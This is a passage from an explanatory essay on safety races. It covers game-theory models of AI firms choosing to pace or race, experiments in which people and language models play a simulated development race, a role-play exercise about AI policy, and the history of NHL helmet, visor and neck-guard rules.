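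Teams in that model commit to a strategy for the whole race, and the disaster risk depends on their conduct, not on how advanced the technology is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the more capable firm is above the threshold, in which case both firms face a hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time) that stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

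A firm's profits grow at rate *α* times its own speed and shrink at rate *β* times its rival's, with *α* larger than *β*. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. Two firms are *pacing* if they both advance at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold, and *racing* if they both go at full speed.

Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. If *R* is the value of racing forever, divided by current profit, the effective hazard is 1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*). If the actual hazard is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that constant.

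The outcome depends on where the effective hazard lies:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Both cutoffs come from comparing the hazard with the gain from extra speed. A racing firm moves faster than a pacing firm by 1 − *g*. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If only one speeds up, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)*α*. The difference, (1 − *g*)*β*, is what a firm gains at its rival's expense by speeding up alone, or loses to its rival by slowing down alone.

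The table uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. It assumes a constant hazard above the threshold. Each value is a multiple of the firm's current profit and shows what a course is worth to a firm that starts level with its rival. The middle column describes a firm that races while its rival keeps pacing no matter what.

| Hazard | Both pace | Race against an unresponsive rival | Both race | Equilibria when firms respond |
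|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | Pacing |

If the firms had to choose permanently between pacing and racing, the values in the row for a hazard of 0.9 would form a prisoner's dilemma. A firm gets 0.417 by racing against a pacing rival, more than the 0.400 it gets when both pace, and only 0.256 by pacing against a racing rival. But the rival can see the firm speed up. If it responds by racing too, the firm gets 0.345, less than if both had kept pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much to each firm as racing together.

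Firms that can see each other's moves and respond immediately need confidence more than enforcement, but they can still get stuck in the worse equilibrium.

At a hazard of 0.3, each firm prefers racing together to pacing together. The firms are therefore not in a trap, which requires that each party prefer everyone to keep the precaution. Racing indefinitely at this hazard is certain to end in disaster, but the firms discount the future heavily enough to accept that. They also count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace in more cases if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

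### Why the leader can afford to slow down

In many of the previous section's models, a firm that holds back gives up its chance of winning while its rivals go on creating danger. Here the danger depends only on the more capable firm, so the leader can remove it alone, at least until the follower catches up, but it loses its lead by doing so.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the other has 0.10. The growth rates are those in the table and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader paces while the follower goes at full speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Racing from the start is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if both firms pace once they are level, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to join in.

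The follower has good reason to pace once it catches up with the leader, because it would then be the one pushing the technology above the threshold, and the disaster would end its profits too. It does not hold back earlier, because it creates no danger while it is below the threshold. Going slowly would also keep the leader waiting longer and make the leader less willing to slow down.

Whether the leader pauses at once depends on how far its technology is above the threshold. Technology above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If the leader is far above it, pausing would mean forgoing growth for a long time while still facing the hazard, so it keeps racing. If it is closer, it may pause immediately or race a little further first. Firms are therefore more likely to agree on restraint before the technology has moved far beyond what they know how to make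 safe.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never stops racing, because the safe interval is worth more than the lead it loses. Permanent racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, since pacing then slows a firm only a little. But confidence still matters, because if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

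Cooperation between the firms is not necessarily safe either. When firms can base their choices on the whole history of the race, Fudenberg and Koh find cases in which both earn more by taking turns developing profitable but risky technology above the threshold than by pacing. An agreement that pleases both firms may therefore be more dangerous than pacing, so outsiders would have reason to examine its terms.

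### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies develop models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between development and release. During the lag, a rival cannot see a new capability, and it brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. The rival may then start racing too, but the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster ends the game.

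With the numbers in the table, firms can sustain pacing at any lag up to about 0.61 units of time if the hazard is 0.9, but only up to about 0.09 if it is 0.6. At the lower hazard, pacing is barely better than racing, so even a small secret lead makes cheating worthwhile. Once the effective hazard reaches (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is possible at any lag, because firms would not want to race ahead even if nobody were watching.

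Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. This would make pacing possible in more cases, but joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. The model assumes that a system is harmless until its release. If an internal system could cause a disaster, a secret sprint would endanger the rival before it knew it had to respond.

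### Stopping for good

The two economists' earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models the opposite problem, in which a firm stops and its rival does not notice. Each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both have stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from moving ahead of a rival stopped at the same level falls to the hazard rate. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. The technology also advances at least as far as a single firm without an active competitor would take it.

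That definite point can come very late. In one example, a firm's share of a growing market depends on how its technology compares with its rival's. With the plotted parameters, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the market splits evenly whatever the firms do, they stop at time 1.0, and the chance of a disaster by then is 22 percent. If a lead wins a larger share, with a sensitivity of 1, they can go on until time 3.5, and the chance by then is 78 percent. Being able to see each other's progress prevents an endless race here, but most of the danger from competition remains.

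When news of a stop arrives late, the first firm to stop keeps losing profits to its rival, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With short delays, all equilibria end in a stop, but each firm would like the other to stop first.

Faster news can even do harm when firms are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. A firm that expects to learn quickly of a rival's stop may wait for confirmation, whereas with slower news it would have stopped at once. Fudenberg and Koh find that, as detection improves, an equilibrium with an early stop can disappear and then return once detection is fast enough. If a firm thinks it very unlikely that its rival is the kind that stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

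### Knowing how capable a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so they can use this information only to judge how close the race is, not to respond to each other.

As the draft by Emery and colleagues showed, that result also depends on luck playing no part. In the published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) put the role of luck into a formula. State 1, with performance *k*₁ (its capability minus its safety), beats state 2 with probability

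*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

Here *e* is the constant 2.718…, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the winner is random. As *m* grows, the better performer becomes certain to win, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is above about 6, where cutting safety almost guarantees victory. At *m* = 6, a state that gives up all its safety while an equally capable rival gives up none wins 99.8 percent of the time. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. In the contest at the start of this section, dropping the precaution raised a rival's chance of winning only to 60 percent.

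As luck matters more, states that know they are nearly equal quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which don't know how they compare with their rivals and are slower to become more careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical races. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the buildup might not have happened if the Soviet Union's true capabilities had been public. With satellites, by contrast, the two countries were close. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led the United States to prioritize its delayed program, and it launched a satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons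 program hidden and avoided setting off a race with its rivals.

These cases show that states react to what they believe about a rival's progress. They are weaker evidence about safety, because they are mostly about how fast states built weapons, not which precautions they dropped. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case to illustrate each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (private or public), so the cases cannot show how often the pattern holds.

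A known gap may not calm rivals who are hostile enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can delay using a technology while they learn to make it safer. If hostility is only moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier version of this model a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high.

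In models of repeated choice, a firm has to know whether its rival is keeping to an agreed pace before it can respond, whereas the danger in one-time races comes from learning that the rival is almost level. Publishing test results for unreleased AI models would reveal both. An evaluator who confirmed only that each company was keeping to its agreed pace would reveal less about their relative positions, and might make restraint possible without encouraging close rivals to speed up.

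## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

The race models predict what rivals would do if they acted consistently on an assumed set of payoffs. An experiment can test whether people who face such payoffs behave as predicted, but not whether the payoffs resemble those of a real race, because the researchers choose them.

### A race for two pounds

The computer scientist The Anh Han helped turn his race model from the previous section, which has safe, unsafe and conditionally safe teams, into a game that people play for money. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

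Each participant played a company competing with a stranger's company for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

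Whoever had taken more steps by then won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Players also earned a small amount in every round:

| | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all of that player's own earnings from the race. Its probability was a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Players who finished behind did not face this risk.

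The next table gives each player's expected earnings if both make the same choice in every round, or if one always chooses Safe and the other always Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Lone Unsafe | Lone Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, both players earn more if both are always Unsafe than if both are always Safe. The third condition for a helmet problem is that each party prefers everyone to keep the precaution, so it fails here, and a rule requiring Safe development would cost both players money. At 60 and 90 percent the condition holds, and the table describes an assurance game, because each player does best by matching the rival. The table would describe a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 percent, a range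 the experiment did not include.

Players did not have to commit to one choice for the whole race, however. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries a setback risk of only 10 percent and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Dropping the precaution therefore gives an edge at all three risk levels. The edge is unusually large because the smallest lead guarantees victory. In the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, such races give rivals the strongest reason to cut safety.

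### When the danger rises

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected each participant's general willingness to take risks to predict how often that participant chose Unsafe. They measured this willingness beforehand by letting each participant pick one of six gambles.

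Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found almost no correlation (−0.015) between how risky a gamble people chose and how often they chose Unsafe.

The study was too small to detect a slight effect of the higher risk, but theory predicted a large one. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of this model, strong imitation leads to Unsafe choices 98 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. People in the study chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels.

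The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that participants in the other groups did not behave as expected. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons). But the groups played on different dates, and their members differed. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and choice of gamble. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that people weigh the harm from dropping a precaution against the edge, as the models assume.

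### Answering a rival's move

With their predictions refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. These analyses are exploratory. A researcher who checks many possible relationships after seeing the data will sometimes find one that arose by chance, so a new experiment would have to confirm the results.

Most clearly, people tended to answer an Unsafe move with an Unsafe move. In the most detailed analysis, the coefficient for the rival's previous choice was 0.607 (*p* = 0.002). This means that a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 for a player who chose Safe in the previous round and is about level with the rival. If that player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, they would do so about 65 percent of the time after a rival's Unsafe move. A simpler analysis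 gave a coefficient of 0.863, which multiplies the odds by 2.4.

Part of this pattern may come from differences between pairs. If some pairs consisted of two reckless people and others of two cautious ones, an Unsafe move would often follow a rival's Unsafe move even if no one reacted to their rival. The preregistered model accounts for this by giving each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, which lowers the coefficient to 0.282, just short of significance (*p* = 0.057). But a pair's general level could itself result from the players reacting to each other in the early rounds, so this model may remove some of the real effect.

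The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to choose Unsafe, is less secure. The coefficient for race position changes sign from one analysis to another. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often (0.106, not significant). In the most detailed one, the direction depends on what both players did in the previous round. The table shows how a one-step lead changes the log odds of choosing Unsafe, so a negative number means players who were behind chose Unsafe more often.

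| Previous round | Effect of a one-step lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 |

Only the first figure comes with a significance test. It is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. The other three are sums of the published coefficients. After both players had chosen Safe, a player who was one step behind had odds of choosing Unsafe about 1.3 times those of a player who was level. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind had lower odds of choosing it again than those who were level.

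The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's character. People inclined to choose Unsafe tend to be ahead because they move faster, which can hide any tendency to become more reckless when behind. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict people's choices from five facts known beforehand, the rival's last move supplied 48 percent of the predictive weight and the gap between the players 14 percent. The program did only somewhat better than guessing. There is therefore better evidence that people respond to what a rival does than that they respond to being behind.

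Neither pattern proves that competition made people less safe, because every participant competed with a rival for a prize. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 units more in every round, whatever the rival did, so people might have chosen it often even without a race to win. Copying the other player's last move is also common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that involve no race. A comparison group playing the same rounds without the 100-unit prize would show how much of the unsafe play came from the contest.

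Older experiments on tournaments provide more direct evidence about the effect of competition. Fernández Domingos and Han summarize them as showing that people often take more risks when this improves their relative performance, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes more of the reward. The effect also varies with the rules and with the person's standing, gender and earlier results. These findings support the idea that rivals give up safety to gain an advantage, but few of the experiments involve a race of many rounds in which risky choices both speed up progress and increase the danger.

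The stakes were also small. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes of their time plus whatever they won, so a setback could cost them at most a bonus of a few pounds. They played one race against an anonymous stranger, whereas a company may face the same rivals for years and has regulators, customers and a reputation to consider. The experiment doesn't show whether these differences would make a company more or less careful than the participants.

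Who bears the harm also matters. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and losing the race removed the danger. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player whose rival is always Unsafe would expect 6.8 units from matching every move, but 16.6 from choosing Safe once and Unsafe thereafter, because staying half a step behind avoids the setback. If the hazard were shared, as in most models of AI races, losing would not protect a player from it. A player might then want to catch up to win the prize, or hold back to make the disaster less likely, and the experiment cannot show which motive would be stronger.

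### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, a team that included both researchers, then had language models play the game. They ran 60 players for each of seven models, and copies of the same model controlled both companies in a race. Over the first five rounds, four of the models chose Unsafe at widely different rates: GPT-5-nano (17 percent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent), Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) and GPT-5.4-nano (54 percent). People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The three Gemini models were the least cautious, at 73 to 83 percent.

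The models also reacted differently to the maximum risk. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices for five of them, with 20 players at each risk level. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
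| 60% | 55.8 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
| 90% | 56.4 | 69.9 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two GPT models' choices barely changed or moved up and down. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Since its overall rate of Unsafe choices was one third, it must have chosen Safe almost every time at 60 percent too. At each risk level, its usual choice earns both players more if both make it throughout the race. But Opus 5 played against copies of itself, which behaved the same way, so the races do not show what it would do if a rival cut precautions at a high risk.

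GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to people's, but this does not show that it played like a person. Pham and colleagues grouped the players by their sequences of moves and positions over the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. Human players appeared in all eleven, while all the Claude Opus 5 players and 93 percent of the Claude Sonnet 5 players fell into just two, both of which began with each side playing Safe. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's players fitted none of the patterns. People averaged 56 percent, but individuals ranged from almost never choosing Unsafe to almost always choosing it, whereas most of the models kept to a narrow range.

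The best predictor of an Unsafe choice also varied by model. For Claude Sonnet 5 it was the rival's last move, as it was for people. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

Describing the company's executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk had made almost no difference to their choices. The comparison is not quite fair, because the description in the prompt was in effect an instruction, while the gamble only measured a preference that people already had.

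It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers retold the game as different stories, the model's share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. They call all their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested.

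Pham and colleagues also tried larger races. Most of the models in the earlier sections predict less safety when more rivals compete, but the results did not follow a clear trend. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding players also changed the earnings in each round and the length of the prompt, so this is a poor test of the effect of an extra rival.

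These results are weak evidence of how people or companies behave, but they show that the payoffs of a race do not alone determine how its players will act. Seven models were given the same payoffs, and some nearly always kept the precaution while others usually dropped it.

### Races in which players can negotiate

Neither the people nor the language models could bargain with their rivals, so the experiments do not show whether players in a race would accept and follow a common rule. Players can make agreements in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI that researchers use mainly for teaching. Four teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, a full game takes four to five hours.

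In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, and decides how to use its research capacity. Teams can keep some moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with the help of dice. The teams race towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys such a system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe, and an unsafe system usually leads to a bad ending for everybody. The exercise therefore has the shared hazard that the two-player experiment lacks.

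*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and student groups. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. At least 39 games included some players with expert knowledge, and in at least ten, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance.

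When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it themselves, either ignoring it until late in the game or trying to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team the chance to wait before it deployed transformative AI. No team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, although many players knew about the dangers and had argued for caution earlier.

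Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare. When teams did make one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one broke the agreement. This looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than an assurance game, since promising to hold back was not enough to make everyone do so, but it is not conclusive. A player in an assurance game would also break an agreement if he expected others to, and the teams had often deceived each other earlier in the game.

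Players sometimes decided to pause development before reaching the most advanced systems, and those games often ended better. The facilitators also associate good outcomes with cooperation between governments and verifiable agreements. This fits the models in which rivals hold back only if they can see whether the others are doing the same.

All these patterns come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, each listed the patterns he remembered, and the three then grouped their lists in a session led by a fourth author who had not run any of the games. They had exchanged experiences for years, so their accounts are not independent. The paper reports most of its findings as happening "often" or "usually", without a count.

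The players, the facilitator's decisions and the events all differed from game to game. A pause may have made a game end well, or cautious players may have been more likely both to pause and to play carefully in other ways. A controlled comparison would change one feature of the game, such as whether teams could verify an agreement, and randomly assign groups to play with or without it.

Some of the patterns also reflect the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments took early action, and they made technology advance faster than they themselves expected. A game that starts from a race cannot show that AI companies are in one, although Axios reported that the exercise validates fears of runaway competition. The players also had nothing real to lose, so their choices cannot show how much danger a company would accept. Players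 representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, but the groups were drawn largely from Europe and the United States, so this mainly shows how they imagined the Chinese government.

The refusals to wait are more informative, because the rules allowed teams to wait and the facilitator pointed this out. Still, the game was about to end, so a team that waited could miss its chance to win, and players would never have to live with the disaster they risked by going ahead.

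## What happened in hockey and motor racing

Most players in the National Hockey League (NHL) were already wearing helmets when Schelling's 1978 book made the bareheaded ones famous. Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020) quotes a statement by the NHL and its players' union that 70 percent of players wore helmets in the 1978–79 season. They did so by choice, because the league did not make helmets compulsory until August 1979. Frank's claim in his Taipei Times column that hockey players left to themselves "invariably skate without helmets" is close to what Newsweek reported in 1969, but it was wrong by 1978–79, the last season in which every player had a choice.

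The 70 percent may be slightly too high, because a high figure helped the league and the union present helmets as normal when they introduced a helmet rule. Barry (2019) also reports in *Helmet holdouts* that about 30 percent of players went without, though he may be relying on the same statement. Still, the 70 percent would have to be badly wrong for Frank's "invariably" to be right.

### How helmets spread without a rule

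If every player faced the same prisoner's dilemma, nobody would wear a helmet until a rule forced him to. That cannot describe the whole league in 1978–79, but it could describe the league of 1969 if something changed in between.

One change was that more players had grown up wearing helmets. In 1965 the Canadian amateur hockey association ordered players aged 18 and under to wear them, according to *Two Sports, Two Systems, One Goal*, a comparison of concussion policies. The oldest players under that order were 22 or 23 when Newsweek ran its report, so most NHL players had been too old for it to cover them. By 1978–79 the oldest were 31 or 32, and nearly every younger Canadian in the league had worn a helmet as a junior. European players also brought the habit. Borje Salming and Inge Hammarstrom had always worn helmets in Sweden and kept them on when they joined Toronto in the 1970s, according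 to the fan blog Vintage Leaf Memories (2011). Helmet use could therefore have risen as older players retired, even if no NHL player changed his mind about helmets.

Many players changed their minds about helmets, in both directions. Barry profiles the last ten NHL players to play without a helmet, and at least six of them had worn one earlier. Harold Snepsts wore one in junior hockey and took it off when he reached the NHL. Guy Lafleur wore one for his first three NHL seasons. Toronto's captain Darryl Sittler started wearing a helmet in the late 1970s, and Montreal's Bob Gainey did so in the 1980s after about a decade without one.

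Veterans like Sittler may have switched because helmets had become common enough that wearing one no longer looked odd, as in a tipping process. They may also have switched because helmets had improved, which might persuade a player to buy one whatever anyone else wore. In the early 1970s General Electric made a plastic helmet with a suspension system and sold it widely at cost, and over the decade manufacturers improved ventilation, comfort and visibility, according to Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet*.

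A count of helmet wearers for each season would help to separate these explanations. Tipping should produce a slow rise and then a fast one, while turnover should produce a steady rise as new players arrive. Barry and Hockey Blog in Canada give a percentage only for the last season before the rule, which is enough to rule out that every player faced a prisoner's dilemma but not to choose among the other explanations. Turnover probably explains a good part of the rise, since many players in 1978–79 had grown up wearing helmets.

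### Bareheaded players in a helmeted league

The 1979 rule covered anyone who signed his first professional contract after 1 June 1979. Players who had signed earlier could go without a helmet if they signed a waiver. Their choices show what a player does when almost everyone around him wears a helmet, which is the evidence that was missing in 1969. A player in that position goes without a helmet if the game is a prisoner's dilemma and wears one if it is an assurance game.

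The number of waivers signed does not show how many players went without helmets, because a player who signed could still wear one. Hockey Blog in Canada's *A No-Bucket List* (2015) reproduces the league's lists for 1979–80, which have 37 names for the New York Islanders, 29 for Minnesota and 2 for Quebec. The lists include several goalkeepers and Wayne Gretzky, who never played without a helmet.

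Barry writes that ten years later, at most ten players were still bareheaded. Many of the others had retired, but Hockey Blog in Canada notes that the vast majority of the men on the lists wore a helmet at some point in their careers. They did so even though they could have played without one to gain an edge over a growing number of helmeted opponents.

According to Barry, the league repealed the helmet rule for the 1992–93 and 1993–94 seasons, so anyone could play bareheaded. This was a clearer test, because if playing bareheaded had been the dominant choice, players across the league should have taken their helmets off. Greg Smyth, a Calgary defenseman, played without his for what he remembers as ten games and then put it back on. Brett Hull played one All-Star Game without his. In the second season of the repeal, Craig MacTavish was the only bareheaded player in the NHL, and he had played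 that way for years. He was the last NHL player to go without a helmet, and he retired in 1997.

Helmet use survived when the rule lapsed, which is the best evidence in hockey's history against a permanent prisoner's dilemma, although it comes from Barry's account alone. The same thing happens in Schelling's league with crossing payoff lines. But helmet use would also have survived if playing without a helmet had never given much of an advantage, or if the helmets of 1992 had become so light and clear that the advantage was gone. The episode shows that players no longer needed a rule to keep their helmets on by then, but not whether they had needed one in 1969.

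The last holdouts rarely talked about gaining an advantage. Ron Duguay disliked having anything on his head and liked how he looked without a helmet. Randy Carlyle said playing without one was a habit and it was too late to change. Brad Marsh wanted to be like the Toronto defensemen he had watched as a boy. Snepsts came closest to the textbook reason when he said he blinked less and heard better without a helmet. None of the players Barry quotes said he would have preferred a league in which everyone wore one. But holdouts are an unusual group, because players who had reluctantly gone bareheaded would have been among the first to switch.

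### Visors and neck guards

The league later dealt with two other pieces of equipment in much the same way.

| | Helmet | Visor | Neck guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary use in the NHL | About 70% in 1978–79 | About a third in 2001–06 | Few players in early 2026 |
| Injuries that drew attention | Bill Masterton (1968), Ted Green (1969) | Marc Staal (2013) | Adam Johnson (2023) |
| First season of the rule | 1979–80 | 2013–14 | 2026–27 |
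| Who is exempt | Players with a professional contract before June 1979 | Players with about 25 NHL games | Players with any NHL game |
| Players still going without | None since 1997 | Three | Most of the league |

*Regulatory Protective Measures and Risky Behavior* (Chong and Restrepo, 2017) reports that 268 of the 833 players active in the NHL from 2001 to 2006 chose to wear visors, clear shields that protect the eyes and upper face. Hardly anyone switched during those years. Six players started wearing a visor, mostly after serious eye or head injuries, and half of them later stopped. Awrey, who broke his vow of 1969, was evidently not the only player to go back on such a decision, and it happened with visors as well as helmets. An injury can lead a league to consider a rule without changing what individual players do. In March 2013 a puck badly injured the eye of Marc Staal of the New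 York Rangers. *Should the NHL mandate visors?* (BMJ, 2013) predicted that the accident would revive the debate, and the league had a visor rule by the next season.

Since then use has become nearly universal. Ryan Reaves's retirement, announced on 16 September 2026, left three players without a visor (Whyno, 2026, *Enforcer Ryan Reaves says he is retiring*). The Hockey News' *Predicting The NHL's Final Visor-Less Skater After Reaves' Retirement* counts 62 other active players who wear visors but are old enough to take them off. So 62 of 65 exempt players, or 95 percent, keep a visor on in a league where nearly every opponent wears one. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that going without is a dominant choice. It does not mean that 62 players changed their minds, since many had worn visors all along and the players who most disliked visors have had 13 years to retire.

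One of the remaining three, Ryan O'Reilly of Nashville, has had sticks nick his face, and his family keep urging him to wear a visor. He told The Canadian Press that "hockey players are creatures of habit" (Associated Press, 2025). That fits the long gap between junior leagues adopting a precaution and the NHL filling up with players used to it.

Neck guards are at an earlier stage. Adam Johnson, a former NHL player, died in October 2023 when a skate cut his neck during a game in England. Two months later the International Ice Hockey Federation voted to require neck guards at its events, and the American Hockey League, one tier below the NHL, has required them since 2024. The NHL's rule applies only to players who had not played in the league before 2026–27. The Hockey News' *Which Sharks Prospects Aren't Affected by the New Neckguard Regulations?* (2026) names a San Jose prospect who is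 exempt because he has played nine NHL games.

Habit seems weaker with neck guards. Sports Illustrated's *The NHL's Latest Rule Change and How It Will Affect Nashville Players* reported that Brady Martin, a Nashville prospect, wore one in the American Hockey League, where he had to, but not in most of his NHL games. At the Winter Olympics in February 2026, every player had to wear one. Associated Press' *Neck guards are mandatory in hockey at the Olympics* (2026) reported that Mark Stone of Canada said he would try playing without it when he got home and would probably leave it on if he noticed no difference. The two-week tournament did not make neck guards common in the NHL, where veterans still seldom wore them by September, though most NHL players had not taken part in it.

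### Rules that bind only newcomers

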